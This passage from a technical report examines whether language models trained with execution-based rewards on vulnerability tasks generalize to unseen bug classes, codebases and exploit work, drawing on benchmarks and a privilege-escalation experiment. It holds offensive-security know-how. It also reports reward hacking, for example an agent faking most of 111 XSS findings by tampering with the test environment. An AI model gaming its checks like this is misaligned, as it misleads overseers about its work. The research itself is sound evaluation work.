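# Does Security Training Rewarded by Execution Generalize Beyond the Bugs It Was Trained On?

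## What execution-rewarded security training is and what generalizing would mean

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owners would not allow, such as leak data, stop working or run the outsider's commands. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can find and trigger such flaws when they run as agents, using software called an agent scaffold that passes their commands to a computer and returns the results. Some of this ability comes from general training on text and code. Since 2025 several groups have also trained models directly on security tasks where a computer can check the outcome, such as whether an input the model wrote crashed the program. In this execution-rewarded training, an attempt earns reward only if running it produces a checkable result.

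It is an open question how far the resulting skill generalizes. A model that has learned to crash image parsers might also be better at spotting a missing permission check in an online store, or it might have learned only about image parsers.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts, was used to find bugs before language models were. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega, 2026) reviews 21 studies, 15 of them on fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. In most of that work, the learner picks from a short menu of ways to alter an input. A language model reads the source code and writes the input itself, so it has more to learn and possibly more that it can apply elsewhere.

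### A bug that crashes and a bug that does not

Here is a memory-safety bug, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not:

```
function save_name(text):
    box = room for 8 characters
    for each position i in text:
        box[i] = text[i]      # nothing checks that i fits in the box
```

If a program reserves space for an eight-character name, a ninth character lands in memory that belongs to something else. An ordinary build of the program may carry on as if nothing had happened, or fail much later in an unrelated place. Security testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer. The compiler then inserts checks at risky points such as memory operations, and a failed check immediately crashes the program on purpose and prints a detailed error report (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *CyberGym*).

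A logic bug looks different:

```
function read_invoice(user, number):
    if user is not logged in:
        return "please log in"
    return invoices[number]   # nothing checks whose invoice it is
```

Any logged-in customer can request and receive another customer's invoice. Every memory access is valid and the function returns normally, so a sanitizer reports no error. This violates the rule that customers see only their own invoices, but that rule appears nowhere in the code.

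Memory-safety bugs occur mostly in C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand. Wang and colleagues cite industry reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which these bugs account for more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. Security workers sort both families into bug classes, which are groups of flaws with the same cause, usually numbered in a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Overflows like the one in `save_name` are one class, and missing permission checks are another.

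### One step of training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it in further stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides these stages into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which includes execution-rewarded training.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model family from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a full-scale training run. In its security tasks, the model receives a project's source code, a compiled program and a description of a known bug, and has to construct an input that triggers the bug, called a proof of concept. Each training step uses 1,568 tasks of all kinds, mostly coding, and the model makes 16 separate attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts in total. In each attempt, the model reads files,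 runs commands and revises its work over on the order of 100,000 tokens (word fragments). At the end of a security attempt, an automatic check called an oracle returns 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

The update then compares attempts at the same task with each other. In its simplest form the credit for attempt *i* is

A(i) = R(i) − average R of the group

where R is the reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts triggered the bug. The average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update makes the words and commands in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Had only one attempt succeeded, it would have received about +0.94, so a rare success pulls harder than a common one. This method has the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced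 it for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The version in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which turns the +0.75 and −0.25 of the example into roughly +1.73 and −0.58.

If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every credit is zero, and Xiaomi drops such groups. A model can learn only from tasks it already solves in some attempts but not all, so the choice of training tasks matters a great deal. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) had this problem with a small model in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. When they included harder challenges, the model succeeded so rarely that it learned to collect only minor rewards, such as those for correct formatting, and they went back to using only easy challenges.

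Those minor rewards are a common way to deal with sparse signals. Muzsai and colleagues gave 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a well-formed tool call and 0.1 for the right answer format. In *Mastermind* (2026), where the trained model writes short strategies for an executor to carry out, the reward rises through milestones numbered 0 to 7. Reaching the last one, a full reproduction of the bug, adds more than the total reward for reaching milestone 3. Schemes like these are execution-rewarded only in their main component, because they also give some credit for good form.

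Execution-filtered fine-tuning is closely related to execution-rewarded training and easily confused with it. Here execution only selects the training examples, and the model then learns from them through ordinary supervised training. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a capable teacher model attempt vulnerability tasks, kept the recorded attempts whose output passed verification, and trained a different model to imitate them in three passes over the data. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) did much the same with 486 verified recordings of agents working on security puzzles.

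The two methods send different signals. Filtering discards failures, so the model gets feedback on what to do more of but none on what to avoid, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that standard filtering also treats every action in a kept recording as equally valid, including detours. Basic GRPO has a similar weakness because it gives each whole attempt one score, but a useless detour also turns up in failed attempts and loses credit there. The source of the behaviour matters most for judging transfer. Yang and colleagues gave their teacher a written procedure for vulnerability analysis, and the trained model picked it up. If such a model improves on unfamiliar tasks, the cause may be a good general procedure from the teacher, so the improvement is weak evidence of what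 a crash reward teaches by itself. Lambert's claim that tuning on human preferences generalizes far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning is about preference rewards, and it would need testing before it could be applied to crash rewards.

### Three oracles

The oracle defines what the training rewards. Security training mostly uses one of three, and each has its own way of being wrong.

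Xiaomi's oracle accepts an input only if its crash matches the known bug's sanitizer report in both the type of error and the topmost project function in which the crash occurred. Xiaomi chose not to accept any crash because large C and C++ projects have dozens within reach, and a model could collect reward by triggering an easy one. The check takes little compute and returns the same verdict every time. The task description comes from the same report and names the exact error type and function, so the model always knows where the crash has to happen.

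Flag matching comes from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program, file or website to recover a hidden string, the flag. The oracle checks whether the submitted string matches the flag. In the training set of Muzsai and colleagues, each puzzle hides a random flag behind a weak cipher, so a model can't succeed by guessing. Elsewhere, a matching flag is weaker evidence that the model exploited a vulnerability. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, traced 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 published challenges and found a demonstrated exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Some of the other flags were in plain view, and a few came from the model's memory. Not all of the remaining cases were cheating, since human reviewers judged that the model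 had worked out 115 of the 127 flags that first appeared in its reasoning. Language-model judges labeled how each flag was obtained, and security researchers who re-checked a sample agreed with most but not all of the labels. Milner and colleagues note that CTF-Dojo's recordings were each verified by the flag, but nobody examined how the model reached it before the recording became training data.

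The differential check needs two builds of the same program, one from just before the developers fixed a bug and one from just after. Yang and colleagues write it as a formula. For a candidate input x, an old build b⁻ and a fixed build b⁺,

V(x) = 1 if b⁻ crashes on x and b⁺ does not crash on x, otherwise 0.

The first condition shows that x triggers a failure. The second links that failure to the flaw the fix removed, because an input that crashes the program for an unrelated reason will usually crash both builds.

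The best-known use of this check is CyberGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including FFmpeg, OpenSSL and cURL. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software and stores a triggering input for every bug it finds. For each bug, Wang and colleagues searched the code changes from the day of the fix for the first that stopped the stored input from causing a crash. They compiled the versions just before and after that change with sanitizers, and had a language model turn the developers' note on the fix into a description, typically about 24 words long. In the main task, the agent gets this description and the pre-fix source code, which has a median of 387,491 lines. It submits inputs, sees how the pre-fix build responds, and tries again.

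CyberGym also has four difficulty levels. At level 0 the agent gets the code and no description, so it has to discover a bug. Level 1 is the main task. Level 2 adds the trace of the crash, with function names and line numbers, and level 3 adds the fix. At every level, the benchmark covers only 28 types of sanitizer crash, almost entirely in C and C++. Wang and colleagues leave logic flaws, cryptographic weaknesses and web applications to future work.

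Xiaomi, which uses CyberGym for evaluation, objects to the differential check as a training reward. If the developers fixed the bug only partly, a correct input still crashes the new build and the check rejects it. If the two versions also differ in other ways, the result can change for reasons unrelated to the bug. Data from Wang and colleagues support the first objection. In their evaluations, 759 generated inputs also crashed the fixed build, and manual inspection found 18 incomplete fixes, which they then corrected in the benchmark. But 35 of the 759 also crashed the newest version of the software, and some of those exposed previously unreported bugs. The differential check scores such a discovery as a failure, and so does Xiaomi's matching rule if the type or location of the crash differs. On a benchmark, this lowers the score by a few points. In a GRPO step where another attempt succeeded,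 it makes the model less likely to repeat what it did when it found a new bug.

### Six distances

Transfer is improvement, caused by training, on tasks that differ from the training tasks in a stated way. To measure it, researchers score the same model before and after training, with the same scaffold and time limit, on a hold-out, which is a set of tasks of a kind left out of training. What the scores show about transfer depends on how "kind" is defined, and there are at least six ways to define it.

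| Distance | Example, after training on overflows in known projects | What training must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| New bugs of a trained class | Another overflow in one of the same projects | The test bugs and their near-duplicates |
| New codebases | An overflow in a project absent from training | Every task from the test projects |
| New bug classes | A missing permission check | Every example of the class, under any label |
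| New tasks | Discovery without a description, or exploit development | All reward and examples for that task |
| Real targets | The current release of software in use | The target, and any setup that points to its flaws |
| Offensive skill in general | Work on web applications or networks | Whole fields of offensive work |

Even generalization to new bugs, the shortest distance, needs careful testing. Public records of old bugs may already be in a model's general training data, so researchers usually split the bugs by date. Wang and colleagues compared success on bugs from before and after each of four models' knowledge cutoffs and found no statistically significant difference. However, the later groups held only 88 to 142 bugs, and a test that small can miss a real effect. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Overlap between training and test sets is a more direct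 problem. CyberGym took 1,368 of its bugs from ARVO, a public collection of OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities, and Yang and colleagues list ARVO and OSS-Fuzz among the sources of their training tasks. Removing the shared bugs would make CyberGym a test of new bugs, but it would still be a poor test of new codebases because the training set would include other bugs from the same projects.

Testing generalization to new codebases requires splitting training and test data by whole project. CyberGym would allow this, since 62.4% of its bugs come from outside its ten largest projects. Bug classes are harder to separate because some closely resemble each other. If a model trained on overflows in one region of memory succeeds on overflows in another, that is little evidence of how it would handle permission checks, so a result on "unseen classes" is hard to interpret without knowing which classes were held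 out. Each held-out logic bug also needs its own oracle to determine whether an attempt succeeded.

Generalizing to new tasks means moving from reproduction (triggering a bug one has been told about) to discovery (finding a bug nobody pointed to), and then to exploit development (turning a bug into control over the target). CyberGym's level 0, which gives agents no description of the bug, illustrates the gap between reproduction and discovery. GPT-4.1 reproduced the target bug in 3.5% of cases without a description and about 9% with one. The model is from 2025 and the absolute numbers are out of date, but 24 words of description more than doubled its success rate. Newer benchmarks test the stages separately. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests whether agents can find a vulnerability, trigger it and then repair it, on 920 cases from 139 projects. Xiaomi uses two other benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench,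 to test what agents can do after triggering a crash.

Real targets lack the convenient oracles. An unknown bug has no fixed build to compare against, so people have to confirm each find. When Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the current versions of 431 projects, it produced 56 crashes, which manual analysis narrowed to 22 distinct new vulnerabilities. Even there, OSS-Fuzz supplied each project with ready-made programs for feeding it inputs, which a company's live network doesn't have. No single test can show whether training generalizes to offensive skill as a whole. Muzsai and colleagues trained on cryptography puzzles and tested on a collection that also covers web, forensics and binary exploitation. That collection extends to new fields, but its tasks are still puzzles with flags.

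A higher score on the trained task is evidence of generalization across the first of the six distances only if the test bugs were new, and it is not evidence for the other five. A model that reproduces more OSS-Fuzz memory errors after training may understand programs better, but it may also have learned the file formats that recur in those projects or how to use one particular scaffold. Xiaomi tested the scaffold explanation by training on four scaffolds and evaluating on three others, and saw gains on those too. However, the test used coding tasks, and a new scaffold is not one of the six distances.

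The definition of transfer requires that security training caused the improvement, and testing this takes a separate control. In Xiaomi's run, security made up 4% of the training tasks, while agentic and competitive coding made up 68%. If the finished model is better at exploit development, the coding tasks could be responsible for most or all of the gain. The control would be to repeat the run without the security tasks and compare the results.

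## What a crash or a captured flag can teach a model, in theory

To trigger either the overflow in `save_name` or the flaw in `read_invoice`, an agent has to find out where the input comes from, follow it through the program, notice a missing check, exploit the gap and look at the result. In `save_name`, nothing compares the text's length with the size of the box, so the agent writes a name of nine or more characters. In `read_invoice`, nothing compares the invoice's owner with the user, so the agent logs in as one customer and asks for another customer's invoice. The two tasks differ mainly in two steps. Noticing a missing check requires an idea of what ought to be there, which is different for each bug, and a sanitizer reports the overflow while no tool reports the leaked invoice. Arguments for transfer mostly rely on the shared steps, and arguments against it mostly rely on these two differences.

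### Work that every bug class shares

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this shared work on tasks that need no bug. Agents had to write inputs that reach 60 chosen branches, places where a program takes one of two paths, deep inside 16 C and C++ programs. Seven models working from the source code alone succeeded on 19.3% of the tasks on average. When the same models could also run a checker that reported how close each input came, the average rose to 36.4%. With the checker, they reached the right function in 75.2% of the tasks, so they usually found the place but often failed to work out what values the input needed.

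An agent looking for a logic bug has the same problem, because its request must pass the login and include a valid number before the missing check matters. Training that makes a model better at inferring such conditions, or at correcting itself after a failed run, should help with both kinds of bug. However, every program in the benchmark is written in C or C++, and the results don't show whether a model that gets better at these programs also gets better at web applications.

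A model can also know what a missing permission check is without learning it from crash training. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that a frontier model knows all the documented bug classes before it is given any task, and that finding a vulnerability means matching code against those classes and then solving for an input that reaches the flaw. If that is right, practice at solving for inputs would carry over to every class the model knows. The essay's examples are mostly memory errors, though, such as stale pointers and mishandled integers, and matching is harder when the flaw breaks a rule specific to one business.

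*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for the idea of shared skills. It reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities as well as it does, and credits general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is Anthropic's account of its own model, and no experiment isolates the cause. It also concerns general skill helping with security work, whereas the question here is whether one narrow kind of security training helps with other kinds of security work.

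The other main argument for transfer is that a reward for outcomes doesn't prescribe a method. In early 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on open-source software and described three memory bugs that it found by different methods, all of which would earn the same reward if the reward were for causing a crash. In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, fuzzing and manual analysis both failed, so the model read the record of past changes, found a security fix and looked for other places that needed it. In OpenSC, which handles smart cards, it searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse. In the image library CGIF, it worked out from the compression method that "compressed" data could be larger than the original.

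Nothing in that account links these habits to crash rewards, and some apply much more widely than others. Looking for unfixed bugs similar to one already fixed works for any bug class, while a list of risky memory functions is useless on the invoice code. Outcome rewards reinforce whichever method succeeds most often on the training tasks. If those tasks are all memory errors in C, that may well be the list of functions.

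### Where the oracle returns zero

A crash oracle gives an attempt that finds a logic bug the same score as one that finds nothing because, as the security company Zellic notes, logic bugs produce no signal like a crash or a hang. If one attempt finds a missing permission check and another in the same GRPO group earns the reward, the update makes the model less likely to repeat the first attempt's search. The same happens when an attempt finds a new crash that the oracle rejects.

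A crash also means the agent doesn't have to judge for itself whether it has found a bug. The sanitizer never reports anything on `read_invoice`, so a model that has learned to test each guess by waiting for a report might drop a correct suspicion there. This would be negative transfer, in which training on one kind of bug makes a model worse at another.

The oracle also influences which bugs researchers look for. In the Opus 4.6 work, Carlini and colleagues focused on memory corruption because it was relatively easy to validate, whereas a program with a logic error keeps working. For Mythos Preview, they give four reasons for the same focus: critical software uses memory-unsafe languages, the easy bugs there are mostly gone (so the remaining ones make a good test), sanitizers separate real bugs from invented ones, and the team knows the field. They also report logic bugs, including login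 bypasses and a case where the Linux kernel deliberately reveals a memory address that it should keep hidden. A model can therefore be good at both kinds, but these results don't show what training produced either skill.

Naming the bug in advance removes the search for a target. Xiaomi's oracle rewards only a crash of the stated type in the stated function, so the agent knows from the start where to go. Reproducing the bug still trains it to find a route to that function through a large project. But Shi and colleagues distinguish deciding what to pursue from working out how to reach it, and such an agent practises only the second. Traxler, a researcher at the security company Vectra AI, writes in *You are the Blackboard* (2025) that people often consider target selection the most important skill of a bug bounty hunter, someone who finds flaws for rewards. Trainers could restore the search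 by withholding the description, but under a crash oracle the model would then learn to search for crashes.

### Skill and inclination

Training can change both a model's skill at finding a kind of bug and its inclination to look for that kind, meaning how much effort it spends on it. Skill and inclination can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, an agent has ten hours to examine a project that contains both crash bugs and logic bugs. Before training, it splits its time evenly. Afterwards, it spends nine hours on crash bugs.

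| | Hours on crash bugs | Crash bugs per hour | Crash bugs found | Hours on logic bugs | Logic bugs per hour | Logic bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| After training | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The trained agent finds crash bugs 50% faster and logic bugs 20% faster, but it finds about three-quarters fewer logic bugs in total because it spends less time looking for them. If it had kept its old timetable, it would have found 0.6 logic bugs. The extra skill therefore added 0.1, and the change in hours removed 0.48. To get back to the 0.5 it found before training, the agent would have to spend a little over four of its ten hours on logic bugs.

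The reward favours the new timetable. When only crashes are rewarded, each hour spent on logic bugs means 0.3 fewer crash finds and brings no reward, so nine hours on crashes is, if anything, too few. The size of the shift would depend on the training tasks. If every task names its bug, the agent doesn't choose how to divide its time, and its inclination may change less than it would in open-ended search with a reward for any crash.

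Skill and inclination need separate tests because this training could make an agent better at finding logic bugs but less likely to look for them. The trained agent could then find fewer logic bugs than the untrained one when each chooses where to search, yet find a logic bug faster when both are given the file that contains it. A skill test gives both versions the same file and the same amount of time. An inclination test gives the agent a whole project containing both logic bugs and the kind it was trained on, without hints, and records how it spends its time.

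The benchmark of Shi and colleagues comes close to having both parts. Besides the 60 fixed targets, it has an open mode in which agents explore a program for 12 hours, choose their own targets and earn a score for reaching code that a fuzzer had not reached in 72 hours. Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had identical success rates on the fixed targets in the same scaffold, 35.0% with the checker and 8.3% without. In the open mode, Kimi-K2.6 found four confirmed bugs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found two. The counts are so small that luck could explain the difference, and a comparison of two separate models doesn't show what training changes. But a laboratory could run both tests on one model before and after crash training.

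Inclination is also much easier to correct than skill. In the Mythos Preview work, Carlini and colleagues had the model rank every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then sent separate agents to separate files, starting from the top. A file that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5, and so might one that handles user logins. With a scaffold like this, someone who wants logic bugs can assign agents to the login code. The ranking is still a weak point because the model does it, and a model trained on crashes might give the login file a lower score.

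A model's inclinations include which verdict it tends to give, as well as where it looks. *Beyond True or False* (2026) describes a risk that a model trained to judge whether code is vulnerable could raise its reward by calling nearly everything safe, without real analysis. The researchers added reward for correctly confirmed vulnerabilities and reported that their trained models did not shift toward answering "safe". Such a shift would have raised accuracy on safe code without improving the models' ability to analyse code.

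### Brumley's case that a crash reward is not enough

David Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, argues that rewarding a crash teaches too little, for two reasons. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI and science officer of Bugcrowd, a security company that sells AI developers training environments, which package vulnerable software with automatic graders. Brumley reports supplying some developers with up to 10,000 environments a month. Bugcrowd's press release for the product (2026) quotes him as saying that "Most AI security training stops too early." His argument is also a reason to buy his company's product, so it needs checking against independent evidence.

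His first reason concerns discovery. Like Xiaomi, he objects that rewarding any crash lets a model keep triggering the easiest bug, and he adds that the model may then never learn to look for others. Naming the bug prevents this but removes much of the reasoning, because the relevant function often fits in the model's working memory and the model no longer has to understand the program. Writing programs with exactly one bug does not work well either. Brumley says half of the hand-made challenges in an earlier contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, contained flaws the designers did not know about, although the agency spent $60 million on the design.

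He proposes to reward an audit. The agent gets a program, hears nothing about how many bugs it contains, and submits as many triggering inputs as it likes. The grader runs each one, groups the crashes by their stack traces (the chain of function calls that led to the crash), and adds any newly proven bug to the list of known ones. It then computes

recall = distinct bugs the agent found / all bugs on the updated list

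precision = valid submissions / all submissions

and combines the two. Brumley does not give the full formula, but describes the two measures as multiplicative. Suppose a program has three known bugs. An agent that submits one input for the easiest has a recall of 1/3 and a precision of 1, which multiply to 0.33. Another agent submits four inputs: two trigger known bugs, one triggers a bug that nobody knew about, and one does nothing. The list grows to four bugs, so its recall and precision are both 3/4 and the product is 0.56. A reward for any crash would give both agents full marks.

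Some of this fits what others have seen. Carlini and colleagues assigned Mythos Preview agents to different files partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, although that repetition arose during a search, without any training. Brumley also says that a model told to find "a bug" adapts to the wording and looks for only one, which would be another change of inclination. But he doesn't compare models trained on audits with models rewarded for any crash, so his claim that the simpler reward stunts a model's growth remains untested. Stack traces are also an imperfect way to count bugs, since one bug can crash a program in several places.

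Brumley's other reason is that crashing a program is far from controlling it. ExploitBench, which he built with the security researcher Seunghyun Lee, scores agents on how far they get with known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. The benchmark has 16 steps, which his article for Bugcrowd groups into five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining limited powers inside V8's protective sandbox, gaining general power to read and write memory, and running any code the attacker chooses. In the talk, Brumley says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos each triggered 39 of 41 bugs, and that several weaker models triggered about half. Mythos reached full control on 30 of the 41, while Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi never did. Brumley says in the talk that GPT-5.5 reached full control on 68% of the bugs, but in the article he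 says it did so on only two.

Even without the GPT-5.5 figure, these results show that a model's crash score is a poor guide to how well it can develop exploits. They are weaker evidence about the effects of training on crashes. As far as Brumley reports, none of these models learned from crash rewards alone. A model that practised only on crashes might still get better at the later steps, because exploit development starts with learning exactly how a bug corrupts memory.

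Rewards that don't match their purpose are a common fault in security research. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that applied reinforcement learning to security, nearly all of which did not involve language models, and judged that 17 had clearly modelled the security task wrongly. Their example is a network defender that earns high reward by locking every account.

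The audit reward and the plain crash reward both depend on an oracle that detects only crashes, so rewarding logic bugs requires a different one. If an agent in an audit correctly reports a missing permission check, the input it submits won't crash the program. The grader would count the report as a false claim, and the agent's precision would fall.

### Oracles for bugs that do not crash

Most training on such bugs has avoided the problem. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, finds that reliable execution signals for vulnerability detection are often missing or weak, and that researchers instead reward models for agreeing with human labels. At least four kinds of oracle that execute code could provide better rewards than those labels.

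One way to find bugs that don't cause a crash is to compare independent implementations. For example, websites prove their identity with certificates, which several separate libraries can check. If one library accepts a certificate that another rejects, at least one may be wrong, although neither has crashed. This differs from the differential check in CyberGym, which compares an old and a fixed build of the same program. The method misses any mistake that both libraries share, and it raises false alarms where the standard permits either behaviour. A model could also collect reward from harmless disagreements, much as it could from easy crashes. The method also requires a second implementation, which most online stores don't have.

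Another approach is to state an invariant, a property that should always hold, and reward inputs that break it. In the invoice example, the invariant would be that no customer receives another customer's invoice. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that infers such properties from the code and tests them on many generated inputs. It found bugs in widely used Python packages, including NumPy and Pandas, but the researchers had to validate the bugs extensively by hand before reporting them. This approach catches only violations of rules that someone thought to state. If the model being trained writes its own invariants, it can also earn reward by stating a false one and breaking it, so people or a separate system would have to supply the rules.

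A planted secret needs fewer rules. The trainer puts a random string in customer B's invoice, gives the agent customer A's password, and rewards the agent for reporting the string. The string is like a capture-the-flag flag, except that it belongs to a particular customer. Flags can in principle teach more than crashes because any flaw that exposes the string earns the reward, whether it's a memory error or a missing check. This test still misses some serious flaws, such as one that lets a customer cancel other people's orders or give himself a discount without reading any secret. The agent also knows that a secret exists and that somebody expects it to be reachable, which it would not know about a real store.

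How the agent got the string also matters. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with cross-site scripting, a web flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser while the server keeps running normally. The agent could read the application's source code and control its test environment. When the oracle checked only whether a script ran in the browser, the agent claimed 111 vulnerabilities, of which 10 were real. In the other cases, it had altered the application or its data directly, inserted the script directly into the test browser, or used powers that a real attacker would lack.

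Lyu and colleagues then built a stricter oracle. It restores a fresh copy of the application for every claim and limits the attacker's part to the attacker's account and the victim's part to ordinary browser actions such as clicks. On 50 applications with no flaws known to the researchers, it confirmed 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them previously unknown, with no false positives. On 45 other applications, each with a known flaw, the agent found that flaw in 36% of cases. The researchers did not train a model on either oracle, but a model trained on the looser one would have been rewarded mostly for cheating.

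Checking whether an attack makes money is the most general of the four checks. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds, so an oracle can run an attack on a copy and check whether the attacker's balance went up. The same check works whether the flaw is an arithmetic error or a missing permission check. Anthropic's *AI Agents Find Smart Contract Exploits* (2025) tested agents on contracts that attackers had exploited and reported the results in dollars. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together found flaws worth $4.6 million in contracts that attackers exploited only after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Few programs outside finance have such a convenient measure of success, and a balance check misses flaws that freeze or destroy funds without enriching anyone. It can also mistake a profitable trade for an attack. The dollar figures depend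 partly on how much money a contract held, which may have little to do with how hard the flaw was to find.

Where none of these fits, trainers can ask a second language model to judge the attempt, but the results are less dependable. Xiaomi rejected model judges for its security tasks because their verdicts on the same input changed from run to run. *VULPO* (2025), which uses a judge's scores to train a model to detect vulnerabilities, reports that its chosen judge made few errors, but that in some of them it claimed the model had missed a vulnerability that the answer plainly named. *From SFT to RL* (2026) points out that a judge can assess the quality of the reasoning, which a right-or-wrong reward cannot, but warns that nobody has yet measured judges' biases systematically. A model trained this way would not be learning from execution, so any gain on logic bugs would be evidence about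 judges rather than about crashes and flags.

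## Experiments that hold out bug families, projects or languages

Researchers can test these arguments by leaving something out of a model's training and then measuring the model on it. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) did this by training with an execution reward and holding out a whole family of attacks. The task is privilege escalation on Linux, in which an agent starts with an ordinary user's account and has to gain root (administrator) access. The oracle resembles flag matching. Each run puts a new random secret in a file that only root can read, and the agent proves it succeeded by reading the secret.

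Most of the weaknesses are careless settings, such as an exposed password or a program with more permissions than it needs. The software runs as designed and doesn't crash. The reward comes from execution, but the flaws are more like `read_invoice` than `save_name`.

### One family of Linux attacks left out

The starting model was Qwen3 4B, an open model from Alibaba that is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Training began with execution-filtered fine-tuning. A larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, attempted a series of practice machines, and the small model learned to imitate 2,000 of its successful attempts. Reinforcement learning followed, using a method close to GRPO with eight attempts per machine. Each attempt received +1 for reaching root or −1 for failing, plus a bonus of at most 0.1 for succeeding quickly.

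Generator programs built the practice machines from ten families of weakness, with new usernames, passwords and file locations each time. For the final test, Normann and colleagues used an existing benchmark of 12 scenarios. They removed values specific to that benchmark from the generators, and a scan of the training recordings found none of them. Ten of the 12 scenarios belong to the trained families. One has no counterpart in training, but the untrained model could already solve it. The last involves Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and the researchers kept that whole family out of training.

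Each version of the model attempted each scenario ten times. An attempt could run for up to 60 rounds of commands, but the main measure is success within the first 20. The untrained model succeeded in 40.8% of its 120 attempts, the fine-tuned model in 79.2%, and the final model in 93.3%. The final model solved all ten trained-family scenarios in every attempt. It solved the Docker scenario twice, and the fine-tuned model never did.

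Ten attempts are too few to measure the Docker result well. With the Wilson method, which the paper uses, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 6% to 51% for two successes in ten, and 0% to 28% for none in ten. The test therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning helped on the withheld family. More attempts would narrow the ranges for Docker, but they wouldn't show how the model does on other families.

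The 93.3% score also depends on the mix of scenarios. If three of the 12 had come from withheld families, and the model had again solved 20% of its attempts at them, it would have scored 80%.

In all eight failed attempts, the model noticed that it had access to Docker and usually gained administrator rights inside a container, but it did not gain them on the machine itself within 20 rounds. Only one of the eight had done so by round 60. Normann and colleagues suggest that a 4B model knows little about Docker, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour a model already has. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is nearly eight times larger, solved the scenario in all ten attempts without this training. Its overall score was only 80.8%, so the small model had become better than Gemma at the trained families but remained much worse at the untrained one.

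If only one family is withheld, a failure could mean that training doesn't transfer to new families or just that Docker is hard for this model. Rotating the withheld family would help separate these explanations, and would be affordable at an estimated $121 for the final training runs. Related families would need to be grouped first, because three of the ten involve ordinary programs with excessive powers and four involve passwords that are exposed, reused or easy to guess. If a model trained on three password families succeeds on the fourth, that doesn't show transfer to a substantially different class of bug.

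More training did not improve the model's success on new machines, even those from the families it was trained on. Normann and colleagues trained with four versions of the reward, for 1,000 steps each. Every 100 steps, they measured success on machines from the same ten families but with values that never appeared in training.

| Reward | Best checkpoint | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Root access only | 88% | 83% |
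| Plus a bonus for few rounds | 90% | 75% |
| Plus a bonus for little running time | 90% | 87% |
| Plus both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

Success on the training machines stayed high throughout, which suggests that the model overfitted to those particular machines. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, and the best of ten noisy measurements is probably partly lucky, so the falls of three and five points may be noise. The fall from 90% to 75% is too large to be noise alone. The small bonus for using few rounds seemed harmless, but it changed the agents' inclinations, and they often tried familiar exploits before looking for any evidence that they would work.

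The choice of demonstrations also mattered. A teacher model that saw hidden solutions made shorter attempts and succeeded more often, but students trained on those attempts solved only 65.2% of new machines, compared with 73.2% for students whose teacher had to search for solutions itself. Each figure comes from 500 attempts. Demonstrations by a teacher that already knows the solution contain little of the searching that a new machine requires.

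Some of the improvement also came from learning a procedure that instructions could have supplied. In a later check, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7% when the researchers cut its instructions down to the bare task. The final model scored 90.0% with the full instructions and 88.3% with the short ones, so training had made the full instructions almost unnecessary. A model that already had a good general procedure would have gained less from training.

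### New bugs from familiar projects

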